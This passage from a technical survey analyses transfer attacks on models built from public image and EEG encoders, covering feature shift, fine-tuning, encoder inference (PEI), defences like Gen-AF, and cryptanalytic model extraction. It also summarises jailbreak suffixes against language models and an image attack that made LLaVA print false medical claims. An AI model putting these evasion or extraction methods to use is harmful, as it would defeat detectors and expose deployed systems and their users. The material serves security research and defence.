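|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.50 | 0.31 or about 0.56 | 1.00 |
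| Swin | 0.51 | 0.28 or about 0.56 | 0.99 |
| DINOv2 | 0.28 | 0.08–0.10 | 0.56 |

For CLIP and Swin, the better of the two wrong encoders with task data was slightly more useful than the right encoder without it. For DINOv2, the right encoder without task data was about three times as useful as the better wrong encoder with it. The encoder's weights are therefore not always more useful than the other information. In all three cases, an attacker with both did about twice as well as one with only the encoder.

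### Why the two papers disagree about feature shift

Arakelyan and colleagues found that an attack that only shifts the features came close to a white-box attack, while Musso and colleagues found that the same attack fell far short. The most likely reason is that the tasks differ. Encoders such as CLIP learn to represent what a picture shows, so a large change in the features tends to change the apparent subject, which a classifier of animals or flowers relies on. A detector of generated images has to ignore the subject, because it should give different answers for a generated dog and a photographed dog.

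Musso and colleagues give a similar explanation. In two-dimensional maps of a CLIP-based detector's features, they found that real and generated images formed separate groups only after the first trained layer of the head. The frozen encoder's features must contain this distinction, since the head can use it, but it accounts for little of their overall variation. An attack on all the features at once therefore uses much of its budget on other variation, like the attacker who changes x₂.

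Pulfer and colleagues' results also suggest that the task matters. They attacked DINOv2 too, and feature shift nearly matched the task-specific attack on everyday objects, but on Musso and colleagues' DINOv2 detector it was less than half as successful as white-box PGD. The comparison is not exact, because Pulfer and colleagues subtracted the average features and took more steps, and either change could have strengthened their attack.

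The number of classes probably matters too. A detector has only two classes, so an attack has only one boundary to cross. If the attack shifts the features in a random direction and the boundary is flat, about half of the shifts point away from the boundary, so no more than about half of the attacks can succeed, however far the features move. The rates of 0.50 and 0.51 for CLIP and Swin are consistent with this, although real feature shifts are not random and the detectors' heads are not linear.

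With more classes, there are more boundaries that a shift in the features could cross. In a space of 384 features, a random shift has an average cosine of zero with the direction towards any one boundary. If the directions towards the wrong classes are independent, the best-aligned one has an average cosine of about 0.08 with nine wrong classes and about 0.13 with 99. Arakelyan and colleagues' datasets had between 10 and 102 classes, so even a badly aimed shift had a better chance of causing an error than it would with fewer classes.

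The papers also count success differently. Arakelyan and colleagues report the share of all images that the classifier gets wrong under attack, while Musso and colleagues include only images it classified correctly before the attack. Suppose a classifier gets 20% of clean images wrong, and an attack fools it on half of the rest without correcting any of its errors. The success rate would be 60% by the first method and 50% by the second. A white-box attack that fooled the classifier on every image would score 100% by both, so the gap between the two attacks would be 40 percentage points by the first method and 50 by the second. This makes feature shift look closer to a white-box attack in Arakelyan and colleagues' figures, but the effect is too small to explain the disagreement unless the victim classifiers were very inaccurate.

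Nobody has separated these causes. An experiment could train two heads on the same frozen encoder, one to classify the subject of a picture and one to predict whether the picture is real, and attack both with the same images, budget and number of steps. Limiting the first head to two classes would show how much of the difference comes from the number of decision boundaries.

The advantage of a stand-in head extends beyond images. In *SW-ProxyCE*, Cong, Liu and Wu (2026) found that a stand-in head built from a few labelled examples beat feature shift on encoders for brain activity recordings.

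Keeping the head secret therefore protects a company mainly when the task is secret too. If only a factory's engineers know which defect its inspection model looks for, an attacker has little information for building a stand-in head. A public detector of synthetic images has almost no such protection. Even for the factory, secrecy may only slow the attacker down. If feature shift succeeds on half of all images, as it did against the CLIP and Swin detectors, an attacker who can use any of several images needs about two attempts on average.

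## How much fine-tuning the encoder weakens the attack

When a company fine-tunes the released encoder, its weights no longer exactly match the ones an attacker can download. Arakelyan and colleagues found that a mismatch in tuning mode weakened transferred attacks more than any other mismatch they tested. But a fine-tuned encoder may keep much of the released encoder's vulnerability because it starts from the same weights. In published tests, the amount it kept has ranged from nearly all to almost none.

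### How fine-tuning turns the gradient

Fine-tuning changes the encoder's Jacobian J(x), and the attacker doesn't have the new one. Even an attacker who guesses the head perfectly therefore computes a gradient that points in a somewhat wrong direction. A step of length ε along that gradient raises the victim's loss by about ε‖g_v‖ cos θ, where g_v is the victim's true gradient and θ is the angle between the two gradients. Fine-tuning can change both ‖g_v‖ and θ.

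The victim's gradient has one part along the public encoder's gradient, which it inherited, and another at right angles to it. An attack step transferred from the public encoder increases the victim's loss only through the inherited part.

| | Inherited part | Part at right angles | Cosine | Rise in loss, transferred step | Rise in loss, white-box step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
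| Inherited part shrinks | 1.2 | 3.8 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| Inherited part stays, new part appears | 4 | 12.7 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 6.7 |

The cosine is 0.3 in both fine-tuned cases, but the transferred attack does less damage than before only in the first. In the second, the model keeps the old weakness and has new ones that a white-box attacker could also use. A tester therefore can't infer the cosine from the drop in accuracy under a transferred attack without also running a white-box attack.

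How much the gradient's direction changes depends on how much fine-tuning changes the weights and, with them, the features. A short run with a small learning rate may leave the Jacobian almost unchanged, while long training on data unlike the pretraining data can change it a great deal. Fine-tuning also changes some layers more than others, which is why Ban and Dong attacked the first layer. The distance between the original and fine-tuned weights is only a rough guide to how much the gradient changes, because a change in one layer can partly cancel a change in the next.

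### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Pulfer and colleagues tested both methods on the image encoders DINOv2, MSN and MAE, which was trained to fill in hidden parts of images. They fine-tuned each encoder on ImageNet, made adversarial examples using the original public version, and measured the fine-tuned models' accuracy on Imagenette's ten classes. The task-specific attack used a classification head.

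| Attack | Encoder | Not fine-tuned | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature shift | DINOv2 | 0.2% | 10.4% | 92.4% |
| Feature shift | MAE | 6.2% | 15.6% | 87.3% |
| Feature shift | MSN | 9.9% | 14.0% | 84.5% |
| Task-specific | DINOv2 | 4.4% | 5.0% | 92.0% |
| Task-specific | MAE | 5.9% | 6.1% | 77.1% |
| Task-specific | MSN | 5.1% | 6.0% | 75.7% |

LoRA gave almost no protection, and full fine-tuning removed most of the attack's effect. Pulfer and colleagues do not give the tuned models' clean accuracy, so the attack may not have caused all of the remaining errors. ImageNet also has more than a million training images, so fine-tuning on it can change the weights a lot. A company fine-tuning on a few thousand photographs might change them less, which could be one reason why AdvEncoder and Lei and colleagues' targeted attack reportedly survived full fine-tuning.

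LoRA adds two matrices, B and A, to change a weight matrix W₀ to W₀ + BA. Pulfer and colleagues used rank 8 and adapted two kinds of matrix in the attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the image. In a layer 384 features wide, such a matrix has 147,456 entries, while B and A together have 6,144. The product BA can alter every entry of W₀, but its output depends on only eight independent directions in the layer's input.

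LoRA's low rank does not limit the size of the change, however, so LoRA may not always preserve an attack. *Snare* (2026) reports the opposite result for language models. It tested adversarial suffixes, which are text that an attacker adds to the end of a request to make the model answer something its developer trained it to refuse. Suffixes made on three families of base models worked well on those models but never on their LoRA-adapted versions. *Snare* is a defence against such attacks, so its adapters may differ from those of ordinary fine-tuning. A suffix also has to produce a particular kind of answer, whereas Pulfer and colleagues' attack succeeds with any wrong label.

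The effect of adapters on robustness also depends on what they learn. *Elytra* (2025) uses LoRA patches to repair vision models. Each patch improved the accuracy of a vision transformer fine-tuned on street images, on both clean and adversarial images. When *Elytra* used ordinary adversarial training instead, accuracy on adversarial images rose as more parameters were trained, but training took longer.

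### An attack from twenty labelled recordings per class

Cong and colleagues give the most detailed comparison of frozen and fully fine-tuned victims. Their attack, SW-ProxyCE, targets encoders for electroencephalograms (EEG), which are recordings of the brain's electrical activity from electrodes on the scalp. The attacker has the public encoder and 20 labelled recordings per class, but cannot query the victim.

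The attacker first passes the labelled recordings through the encoder and averages the features of each class. These averages are the class prototypes, written p_c for class c. A new recording x with features z(x) gets a score for each class, the cosine similarity to its prototype:

s_c(x) = cos(z(x), p_c).

A softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the loss is high when the true class y has a low one:

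L = −log( exp(s_y) / Σ_c exp(s_c) ).

Suppose the true class scores 0.8 and the three other classes score 0.2, 0 and −0.2. The true class then has a probability of 42% and the loss is 0.86. If an attack lowers the true class's score to 0.3 and raises the score of 0.2 to 0.6, the probability falls to 27% and the loss rises to 1.31. The prototypes replace the missing head, so the attacker doesn't have to train a classifier.

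EEG recordings of the same class differ widely between people and between sessions. Much of this variation lies along a few directions in feature space, which can dominate the cosines even if they do little to distinguish the classes. Whitening reduces their influence by dividing the features along each direction by their standard deviation within classes. The attacker subtracts each class's average from the features of its recordings, pools what remains, and finds the main directions of variation and the variance λⱼ along each.

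With four classes and 20 recordings of each, only 76 independent directions are left after this subtraction, and the variance estimates are unreliable. The smallest estimates tend to be too small, and whitening then magnifies exactly those directions. Shrinkage pulls every estimate towards the average variance λ̄:

λⱼ′ = 0.6 λⱼ + 0.4 λ̄.

If the average variance is 1 and two directions have estimated variances of 0.01 and 4, ordinary whitening multiplies the first direction by 10 and the second by 0.5, a ratio of 20. Shrinkage changes the variances to 0.406 and 2.8 and the multipliers to about 1.57 and 0.60, which reduces the ratio to 2.6. The attacker computes the prototypes in this rescaled space and keeps the scaling and the prototypes fixed.

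The attack is a single FGSM step with a budget of 0.1, computed through the public encoder. Cong and colleagues normalise each channel of a recording to a standard deviation of 1, so the step changes each value by a tenth of a standard deviation.

The experiment compared several ways of using the same labelled recordings to attack classifiers of imagined movements. The classifiers had not been trained on data from the person whose recordings were attacked. The table shows the fall in balanced accuracy (the mean of the per-class accuracies), averaged over three encoders and both tuning methods.

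| How the attacker uses the labelled recordings | Average fall |
|---|---|
| Push features towards the nearest rival class | 5.5 points |
| Train a substitute classifier | 8.7 points |
| Prototypes without whitening | 13.7 points |
| Prototypes with ordinary whitening | 13.6 points |
| Prototypes with shrinkage whitening | 20.1 points |

Ordinary whitening brought no gain on average. It helped with two of the encoders but roughly halved the attack's effect on the third, LaBraM.

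### Frozen and fine-tuned victims compared

The main experiment covered three tasks: recognising which of four movements a person imagines, recognising one of three emotions, and detecting epileptic seizures. Balanced accuracy is important for seizure detection because only 9% of the data show a seizure, so a model that never reports one would have 91% ordinary accuracy. Cong and colleagues tested 36 configurations, combining the three tasks with three general-purpose encoders, two tuning methods, and two kinds of test (on new people and on people whose recordings the victim model had trained on).

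SW-ProxyCE lowered balanced accuracy by an average of 22.90 percentage points, compared with 5.93 for Pulfer and colleagues' feature-shift attack. SW-ProxyCE's average drop was 31.78 points against linear probes and 14.02 against fully fine-tuned victims, so fine-tuning removed more than half of the effect. Fine-tuning also improved average clean accuracy from 57% to 63%. The feature-shift attack weakened less, from 6.9 points to 5.0, but it did little damage even against linear probes.

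These averages conceal very different cases. The table gives balanced accuracy before and after SW-ProxyCE for people whose recordings the victim had trained on.

| Task and encoder | Linear probe | Fully fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined movement, LaBraM | 54.37% → 2.18% | 49.80% → 4.56% |
| Imagined movement, CBraMod | 50.20% → 1.39% | 56.35% → 49.01% |
| Emotion, CBraMod | 74.73% → 24.88% | 87.00% → 72.46% |
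| Seizures, Neuro-GPT | 70.46% → 39.79% | 85.51% → 63.40% |
| Seizures, CBraMod | 70.52% → 54.93% | 81.80% → 77.37% |

On the imagined-movement task, full fine-tuning protected CBraMod well but LaBraM hardly at all. LaBraM was also less accurate after fine-tuning than with a linear probe, so fine-tuning may have changed little that mattered for the task. Cong and colleagues say that fine-tuning weakens the attack by altering the encoder's representation, which is plausible, but their experiments do not test this directly. They did not measure the distance between the original and fine-tuned weights or the angle between the two encoders' gradients.

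A fourth encoder, MIRepNet, was pretrained specifically on imagined movements. Fine-tuning did not protect it. Accuracy fell by 49 and 60 points in the two tests after fine-tuning, compared with 44 and 48 points with linear probes. Cong and colleagues suggest that specialised pretraining preserves more of the structure relevant to the task. An encoder that already suits the task may also need to change less during fine-tuning, although MIRepNet's different preprocessing could have played a part.

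A stronger search on the public encoder does not make up for the changed weights. When Cong and colleagues replaced the single-step attack with PGD, the average loss grew from 31.8 to 37.2 points for linear probes, but only from 14.0 to 14.9 for fine-tuned victims. One would expect this if the public encoder's gradient points in the wrong direction for the fine-tuned model, since more steps then mainly improve the attack on the public encoder. A larger budget helped the attacker more. Even so, fine-tuning reduced the average loss more than a fourfold cut in the budget did, since fine-tuned victims lost 20.8 points at a budget of 0.2 and linear probes lost 22.6 at 0.05.

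### What the EEG results leave open

Many of the victim models were poor classifiers even before the attack. On new people, the general-purpose encoders had a balanced accuracy of 41% to 55% on imagined movements (chance is 25%) and 54% to 68% on seizures (chance is 50%). A weak model has fewer correct answers to lose, so drops in percentage points are hard to compare between settings. The attack success rate, which partly corrects for this, averaged 60% for linear probes and 28% for fine-tuned models.

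The attacker's labelled recordings came from the same pool as the victim's training data, though Cong and colleagues kept the two sets separate. Real attackers may have to get recordings from elsewhere. In an additional test on imagined movements, the attacker used recordings of one person from a different dataset, made with different equipment, and the average fall over six configurations was 16.70 points. In the main test, the average fall was 20.1 points for the same six configurations and 22.90 points overall. But the attacker had 74 recordings per class from the other dataset and only 20 in the main test. With 100 per class from the victim's own pool, the fall reached 30.3 points, so using outside data probably weakens the attack by more than the 3.4-point difference between the two six-configuration averages suggests.

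SW-ProxyCE also uses the true label of the recording under attack. An attacker can see what a photograph shows, but can't look at an EEG trace and tell which movement the person imagined. The attacker could instead use the class whose prototype is nearest to the recording, but when that guess is wrong, the attack may push the recording towards the right answer.

Cong and colleagues did not run a white-box attack on the victims, so it is unknown how much of the damage from such an attack SW-ProxyCE achieves. Because accuracy cannot fall below zero, their figures do give a minimum share. For LaBraM fine-tuned on imagined movements, SW-ProxyCE removed 45.24 of 49.80 accuracy points, which is at least about 91% of what any attack could remove. For CBraMod fine-tuned on seizures, it removed 4.43 of 81.80 points, so the minimum is only 5%. The fine-tuned CBraMod might resist every attack of this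 size, or it might lose most of its accuracy to an attacker who had its weights.

### Fine-tuning to remove the inherited weakness

Ordinary fine-tuning isn't designed to protect a model from these attacks, and it may not do so. Zhou and colleagues designed Gen-AF to make protection a goal of fine-tuning. They first tried existing defences on models built from public encoders. With adversarial training of the head alone, the average success rate of two attacks, AdvEncoder and Ban and Dong's, stayed above 50%. Adversarial training of the whole model gave more resistance but damaged the encoder's useful pretrained features.

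Gen-AF tries to avoid this damage with two stages of training. In the first, it trains the whole model on adversarial versions of the company's images, with a learning rate 50 times lower for the encoder than for the head. It also adds a penalty that preserves the arrangement of images in feature space. For each pair of images i and j, let Wᵢⱼ measure how far apart their features are compared with other pairs, with a superscript c for the clean images and a for the adversarial ones. The penalty is

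Σᵢⱼ [ Wᶜᵢⱼ log(Wᶜᵢⱼ / Wᵃᵢⱼ) + (1 − Wᶜᵢⱼ) log((1 − Wᶜᵢⱼ) / (1 − Wᵃᵢⱼ)) ],

which is zero when the two arrangements match. Training minimises the adversarial loss plus 20 times this penalty.

The second stage tries to recover accuracy on clean images. For each layer, Gen-AF looks for the small change in that layer's weights that most increases the loss on adversarial images. If even this change has little effect, the layer contributes little to robustness. Gen-AF then uses clean images to retrain the 20% of layers with the smallest effect and freezes the others.

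For an encoder pretrained on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR, a method that learns from unlabelled images, accuracy on STL-10 after the first stage was 77.8% on clean images and 75.9% under attack. After the second stage, it was 82.1% and 77.5%. The low learning rate for the encoder was essential. When Zhou and colleagues used a single optimiser for the whole model, both accuracies were below 40%.

They also compared Gen-AF with other forms of adversarial training on a SimCLR encoder pretrained on ImageNet. One was TRADES, a widely used method that balances clean accuracy against robustness.

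| Training on STL-10 | Clean accuracy | Under Ban and Dong's attack | Under AdvEncoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62.8% | – | – |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 22.2% | 21.0% | 19.0% |
| TRADES | 50.8% | 50.6% | 50.7% |
| Gen-AF | 68.7% | 65.5% | 62.3% |

The PGD-trained model was barely usable even without an attack, much like Gen-AF with a single optimiser. Part of Gen-AF's lead may therefore come from better learning rates rather than from its other components.

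The full evaluation covered twenty small encoders, six datasets and five universal attacks, each limited to changes of 10/255. For encoders pretrained on ImageNet, Gen-AF's accuracy averaged 81% on clean images, 73% under Ban and Dong's attack and 71% under AdvEncoder. Accuracy was far lower for some combinations of encoder, dataset and attack. One victim model, built on a CIFAR-10 encoder and trained on 20 ImageNet classes, fell from 84.4% to 14.2% under Ban and Dong's attack.

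In ZePAD, Lei and colleagues address the same conflict between robustness and accuracy by using separate encoders for each. They fine-tune two public encoders to resist attacks and add a third, trained locally, to preserve accuracy on ordinary images. The company then has to maintain three encoders instead of one.

The Gen-AF figures come from the method's designers, who made the universal attacks on the public encoders before Gen-AF changed the weights. They show that Gen-AF makes attacks built on the public encoder much less effective against the victim, but not that the victim is hard to attack in general. The published algorithm makes its adversarial training images only once, before training starts, so robustness to them may not extend to attacks on the finished model. An attacker who knows about the defence could also download the public encoder, apply Gen-AF with similar images and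 attack the result, which may be much closer to the victim than the public weights are.

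## Finding the encoder in use, or a copy that computes the same function

An attack through a released encoder depends on the attacker having the encoder that the target service uses. A company does not have to say which encoder it used, and a guess based on download counts can be wrong. Fu and colleagues showed that an attacker can check the guess by sending a few hundred images to the service. An attacker who cannot get the exact encoder may still succeed with a copy that computes the same function.

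### Testing candidate encoders through the service

Images that look nothing alike can have almost the same embedding, because an embedding contains far fewer numbers than an image. A square of coloured noise may have almost the same embedding as a photograph of a sheep under one encoder and a completely different embedding under another. The head receives only the embedding, so a service that uses the first encoder will tend to give the noise and the sheep the same answer, whatever its task, while a service that uses the second probably won't.

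Pre-trained Encoder Inference (PEI) applies this idea to a list of N candidate encoders. The attacker takes ten ordinary photographs. For each candidate fᵢ and photograph xⱼ, the attacker starts from random pixels and adjusts them to minimise

‖fᵢ(x) − fᵢ(xⱼ)‖².

Five random starts per photograph give 50 synthetic images for each candidate. Lei and colleagues' targeted attack also matches the features of a chosen image, but in PEI the attacker doesn't have to keep the change small. The attacker then sends the photographs and the synthetic images to the service. A candidate's score ζᵢ is the share of its 50 images that get the same label as the photograph whose features they were made to match.

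To decide whether one score stands out, the attacker computes

zᵢ = (ζᵢ − ζ̄) / s,

where ζ̄ is the average of the N scores and s is their sample standard deviation. If exactly one candidate has a z above 1.7, the attacker concludes that the service uses that encoder. Otherwise, the attacker concludes that the service's encoder is not on the list.

Fu and colleagues assume that the attacker can only query the candidates, as with encoders that suppliers rent out. The attacker then has to estimate each gradient by picking 100 random directions and comparing the loss a short step forwards and a short step backwards along each. That takes 200 queries for every step of the search, so one candidate costs

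10 photographs × 5 images × 100 steps × 200 queries = 1,000,000 queries.

Commercial suppliers charge up to about $0.0001 per image, so each candidate costs at most $100. If the weights are public, the attacker can compute the gradients directly, and the same search takes only 5,000 gradient computations. In either case, testing six candidates sends the company under attack only 300 synthetic images and ten photographs, so a query limit would have to be strict to prevent the test.

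### How well the test worked

Fu and colleagues built 18 image classifiers by adding a head to each of six frozen encoders for each of three datasets (CIFAR-10, a set of house numbers, and Food-101, which has food photographs in 101 classes). The six candidate encoders were CLIP, the small network MobileNetV3, and two versions each of ResNet-34 and ResNet-50, one from Hugging Face and one from Microsoft. PEI identified the encoder in 16 of the 18 classifiers. It could tell the Hugging Face and Microsoft versions apart, so the synthetic images depend on an encoder's weights and not just its architecture. The table gives some of the results.

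| Classifier | Right candidate's score | Best wrong candidate's score | Right candidate's z | Identified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 (Hugging Face) | 52% | 2% | 2.04 | Yes |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 (Microsoft) | 54% | 42% | 1.94 | Yes |
| Food-101, CLIP | 2% | 0% | 2.04 | Yes |
| House numbers, ResNet-50 (Microsoft) | 30% | 24% | 1.54 | No |
| House numbers, MobileNetV3 | 6% | 24% | −1.94 | No |

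Wrong candidates can score well by luck. On the CIFAR-10 classifier that used CLIP, all five wrong candidates scored 20%. This would happen if the classifier gave every noisy image the same label and two of the ten photographs also had that label.

The head made little difference to PEI's results. Fu and colleagues retrained it five times for each classifier, and PEI never identified the wrong encoder, although it sometimes identified none. On two of the CIFAR-10 classifiers, heads with one to four layers gave almost the same z values.

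Fu and colleagues also tested LLaVA. It gives no class labels, so they prompted it to rate from 0 to 1 how similar each synthetic image was to its photograph, and used the rating as the score. The seven candidates were all versions of CLIP or OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP. The correct encoder scored 0.73 (z = 1.88), and the best wrong one scored 0.66. They then used the correct encoder's gradients to make images that look like harmless mosaics but have nearly the same embedding as a picture of written text. LLaVA output the text, which contained false medical claims. They show two examples, each the best of 16 attempts, and give no success rate.

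Compressing incoming images as JPEGs stopped PEI on the two classifiers where Fu and colleagues tried it, but PEI worked again when they enlarged the synthetic images from 64 to 512 pixels per side. They suggest combining several encoders instead, since PEI assumes a service uses only one. All the classifiers had frozen encoders. PEI relies on matching an embedding closely, so it may work less well on a fine-tuned encoder.

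### What the threshold of 1.7 means with few candidates

Three of the right candidates in the results have the same z of 2.04 or close to it, even though their scores range from 2% to 54%. The formula for z explains why. Suppose one candidate scores higher than the others by d, and the other N − 1 all have the same score. The average is then d/N above the common score, so the high score is d(N − 1)/N above the average. The sample standard deviation works out at d/√N. Dividing gives

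z = (N − 1)/√N.

This z does not depend on the difference d, and it is the largest that any set of N scores can produce. It is 1.5 for four candidates, 1.79 for five and 2.04 for six, so an attacker needs at least five candidates for any of them to pass 1.7.

A z of 2.04 therefore shows that one candidate scored higher than the rest, but not by how much. The identification was correct for the Food-101 classifier that used CLIP, but the right candidate's score of 2% came from a single match in 50 images, which could easily be luck.

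A similar result can lead to a wrong identification when the right encoder is missing from the list. Fu and colleagues removed the right candidate for each of the six CIFAR-10 classifiers and got one wrong identification, with the Hugging Face version of ResNet-34, although their introduction states that PEI never makes this mistake. The remaining candidates scored 2%, 0%, 0%, 0% and 0%, which gives the 2% candidate a z of 1.79, above the threshold of 1.7. Fu and colleagues chose that threshold because a normally distributed score exceeds it only 4.45% of the time. The 4.45% figure is unreliable with so few candidates, because the score being tested also affects the average and the standard deviation. An attacker could avoid such mistakes by also requiring a minimum number of matches or by sending more images.

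The rule can also miss an encoder that appears on the list twice. If two of six candidates are identical and score d above the other four, the average is d/3 above the lower score and the standard deviation is about 0.516d. Each copy then has a z of

(2/3)d / 0.516d ≈ 1.29,

and the attacker following the rule would conclude that neither is in use. An attacker who looks at the scores would see the tie, though, and could use either copy, because both have the same gradients.

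### Why equal functions have equal gradients

Two models can have the same gradients without having the same parameters. They only need to be functionally equivalent, which means that they give the same output for every input. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, point out that nobody can recover the exact parameters of a ReLU network from its outputs, because many sets of parameters produce the same outputs. (A ReLU unit passes on its input if that is positive and outputs zero otherwise.) Several changes leave the function as it was:

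- Reordering: one can swap two units in a layer, along with the weights into and out of them.
- Rescaling: one can multiply the weights and bias going into a ReLU unit by a positive number and divide the weights going out by the same number. For example, 3·ReLU(2x + 1) equals ReLU(6x + 3) for every x.
- Rotating the embedding: one can replace the encoder f(x) with Rf(x), where R is a rotation matrix, and a linear head's weights W with WRᵀ. Since RᵀR is the identity matrix, WRᵀRf(x) = Wf(x).

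To see why equivalent models have the same gradients, let F and G be two differentiable models that agree everywhere in an open set U, which is a region where every point has some room around it. Take a point x in U and any direction v. For small enough t, the point x + tv is also in U, so

(F(x + tv) − F(x)) / t = (G(x + tv) − G(x)) / t.

As t shrinks to zero, the left and right sides become the slopes of F and G in direction v. These slopes are equal in every direction, so the gradients are equal too. If the models agree throughout the region the attack can reach, running PGD on both with the same loss, starting point and step size produces the same steps. A white-box attack on the copy is then also a white-box attack on the victim.

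ReLU is not differentiable at zero, so where a unit switches on or off, the computed gradient can depend on the network's parameters as well as the function it computes. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x everywhere, so its slope at zero is 1, but software that sets the slope of ReLU at zero to 0 computes 0. An attack will rarely land exactly on such a point.

The argument applies to whole models, and two equivalent models can still contain different encoders. In the two-dimensional example earlier, the encoder was (x₁, 5x₂) and the head used only the sign of the first feature. Replacing the encoder with (x₁, x₂) changes none of the model's answers. But a feature-shift attack on the original encoder puts its whole budget into x₂, while on the replacement, changing x₂ shifts the features no more than changing x₁ does. Rotation doesn't cause this problem, because it preserves the distances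 and angles between features. An attacker with a rotated copy of the victim's encoder can run the same feature-shift attacks, or train a stand-in head on the rotated features, without knowing R.

### Why nearly equal outputs are not enough

Two models whose outputs are almost equal can have very different gradients. Let

G(x) = F(x) + 0.001 · sin(10000x).

The outputs of F and G never differ by more than 0.001, but their slopes differ by 10 · cos(10000x), which can be as much as 10. Where F has a slope of 2, the slope of G varies between −8 and 12, and at about 44% of points it has the wrong sign. An attacker who uses G as a copy of F and steps along G's gradient from one of those points will move in the wrong direction.

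Close outputs do guarantee that strong adversarial examples transfer. Suppose each class score differs by at most τ between the two models at every input. If an input makes a wrong class lead the right one by more than 2τ on the copy, the victim will misclassify it too. Such an input can be hard to find, because the copy's gradient may not lead to it. But the copy can also be easier to attack than the victim. If the attacker has the smooth model F and the victim is G, F's gradient will usually be a better guide than G's.

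Fidelity, the share of chosen inputs on which the copy and the victim give the same label, is a weaker standard than either of these. It does not measure how closely their gradients match, and if the chosen inputs are ordinary test images, it is also a poor guide to how often the two agree on images an attacker would make.

### Copies trained on the victim's answers

The simplest way to copy a model is to send it many inputs and train a new model on its outputs. Jagielski and colleagues tested how close such a copy can get under ideal conditions, using Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images. They measured fidelity on test images, on adversarial images made by running FGSM on the victim, and on random pixels. Some copies used the same random seeds as the victim, which fixed the starting weights and the order of the training examples.

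| Inputs | Same seeds as the victim | Different seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Test images | 93.7% | 93.4% |
| Adversarial images | 73.6% | 67.1% |
| Random pixels | 65.7% | 60.2% |

Even with the same seeds, small variations in GPU calculations led to different models. These models disagree much more often on adversarial images than on ordinary ones. The result for adversarial images is not a transfer rate, because an attacker would make the images on the copy rather than on the victim.

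High fidelity on ordinary images may also just mean that both models are accurate. In another experiment, the victim was a 193-million-parameter classifier trained on a billion Instagram images. Jagielski and colleagues trained one model on the victim's outputs for all 1.3 million ImageNet training images, and another on ImageNet's own labels, without using the victim. Fidelity to the victim, based on the models' top five labels, was 96.2% for the first model and 95.1% for the second.

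Knowing the victim's encoder makes it much easier to copy the rest of the model. Fu and colleagues sent 50,000 ImageNet images to classifiers built on the Hugging Face version of ResNet-50 and trained three copies on the outputs. The first copy used the same encoder with a new head, the second used CLIP with a new head, and the third was a small network trained from scratch. The table gives fidelity on each task's test images, first when the classifier returned scores for all classes, then when it returned only the top label.

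| Copy | CIFAR-10 | House numbers | Food-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim's encoder | 98.16% / 92.80% | 62.02% / 28.48% | 76.35% / 54.71% |
| CLIP | 73.69% / 69.12% | 8.16% / 7.00% | 24.14% / 20.48% |
| From scratch | 19.38% / 15.82% | 14.25% / 11.89% | 2.49% / 3.65% |

Copies built on CLIP were worse than copies built on the victim's own encoder, even though CLIP is the better encoder for all three tasks when a company trains the head on the right data. Copies built on the victim's encoder matched the victim well on CIFAR-10 but not on house numbers, which look little like ImageNet photographs. Fu and colleagues did not test whether adversarial examples made on these copies fool the victim. Musso and colleagues' results with stand-in heads suggest that many would, at least when the attacker's images resemble the victim's training data.

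### Copies computed from the victim's answers

For some small networks, an attacker can calculate the weights instead of training a copy. The method relies on the fact that a ReLU network is made up of linear pieces, with a crease wherever a unit switches on or off. Take a network with one hidden unit,

F(x₁, x₂) = 3 · ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ − 1).

The gradient of F is (0, 0) on one side of the crease, where F is zero, and (6, −3) on the other. An attacker can measure both gradients by querying points close together, and the change between them shows that the unit's weights are in the ratio 2 to −1. The actual weights remain unknown, but the attacker doesn't need them, because rescaling gives an equivalent network.

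Jagielski and colleagues applied this method to networks with one hidden layer. They searched for creases along a straight line through the input space by measuring the slope at two points and calculating where the two linear pieces would meet. They then queried that point to check whether the calculation was right or there was more than one crease in between. Once they had found a crease for every hidden unit, they used extra queries to determine on which side of its crease each unit switches on, then solved linear equations for the output layer.

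Copying a handwritten-digit network with 12,500 parameters this way took about 150,000 queries, and the copy agreed with the victim on all 10,000 test images. With 100,000 parameters, it took about 1.2 million queries and agreement was 99.98%. Jagielski and colleagues copied networks with up to 400,000 parameters by calculating the first layer and then using training to correct errors. Agreement for the largest was 99.31%.

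Adversarial examples made with PGD on these corrected copies fooled the victim 100% of the time at every size tested. The gradient argument predicts this result, but the experiment is not a strict test of it. The victims were small and undefended, and the attacks used ordinary budgets, so most of the examples may have gone well past the decision boundary. Even the copy that disagreed with its victim on 0.69% of test images had perfect transfer.

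The method also needs more information than most services give. The attacker has to see the raw class scores with 64-bit precision, and the network must have fewer hidden units than inputs. Jagielski and colleagues acknowledge that rounding the scores or returning only labels would stop the attack. Later papers have removed some of the limits:

- *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* extended the approach to deeper networks. It describes copying a digit classifier with 100,000 parameters in under an hour, using about 3 million queries. The copy's outputs differed from the victim's by at most about 0.00000003 on any input.
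- *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) greatly reduced the computing time for larger networks. It demonstrates the attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier with eight hidden layers and about 1.2 million parameters.
- *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) needs only the winning label, and copied networks with up to 100,000 parameters within several hours on one processor core. Labels cannot reveal the scale of the scores, because multiplying all scores by the same positive number changes no label, so the copy matches the victim only up to such a factor. For two classes, this factor doesn't change the sign of any entry in the gradient, which is all that PGD uses under an L∞ budget.

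According to *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026), existing cryptanalytic extraction attacks assume that the attacker knows the network's architecture, which companies usually keep secret. If a downstream model uses a frozen public encoder, the attacker already knows most of the architecture and only has to copy the head. A head with 128 hidden units that maps the small DINOv2 model's 384 features to ten scores has 50,570 parameters, well within the range of these attacks.

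However, the attacker can't send feature vectors directly to the head. Each query has to be an image whose features lie at exactly the right point, and small errors in the features would make the creases harder to locate. This problem doesn't arise with a linear head, which has no creases. Jagielski and colleagues describe a similar problem with the later layers of deep networks, where the attacker has only indirect control over each unit's inputs, but they did not test heads on public encoders.

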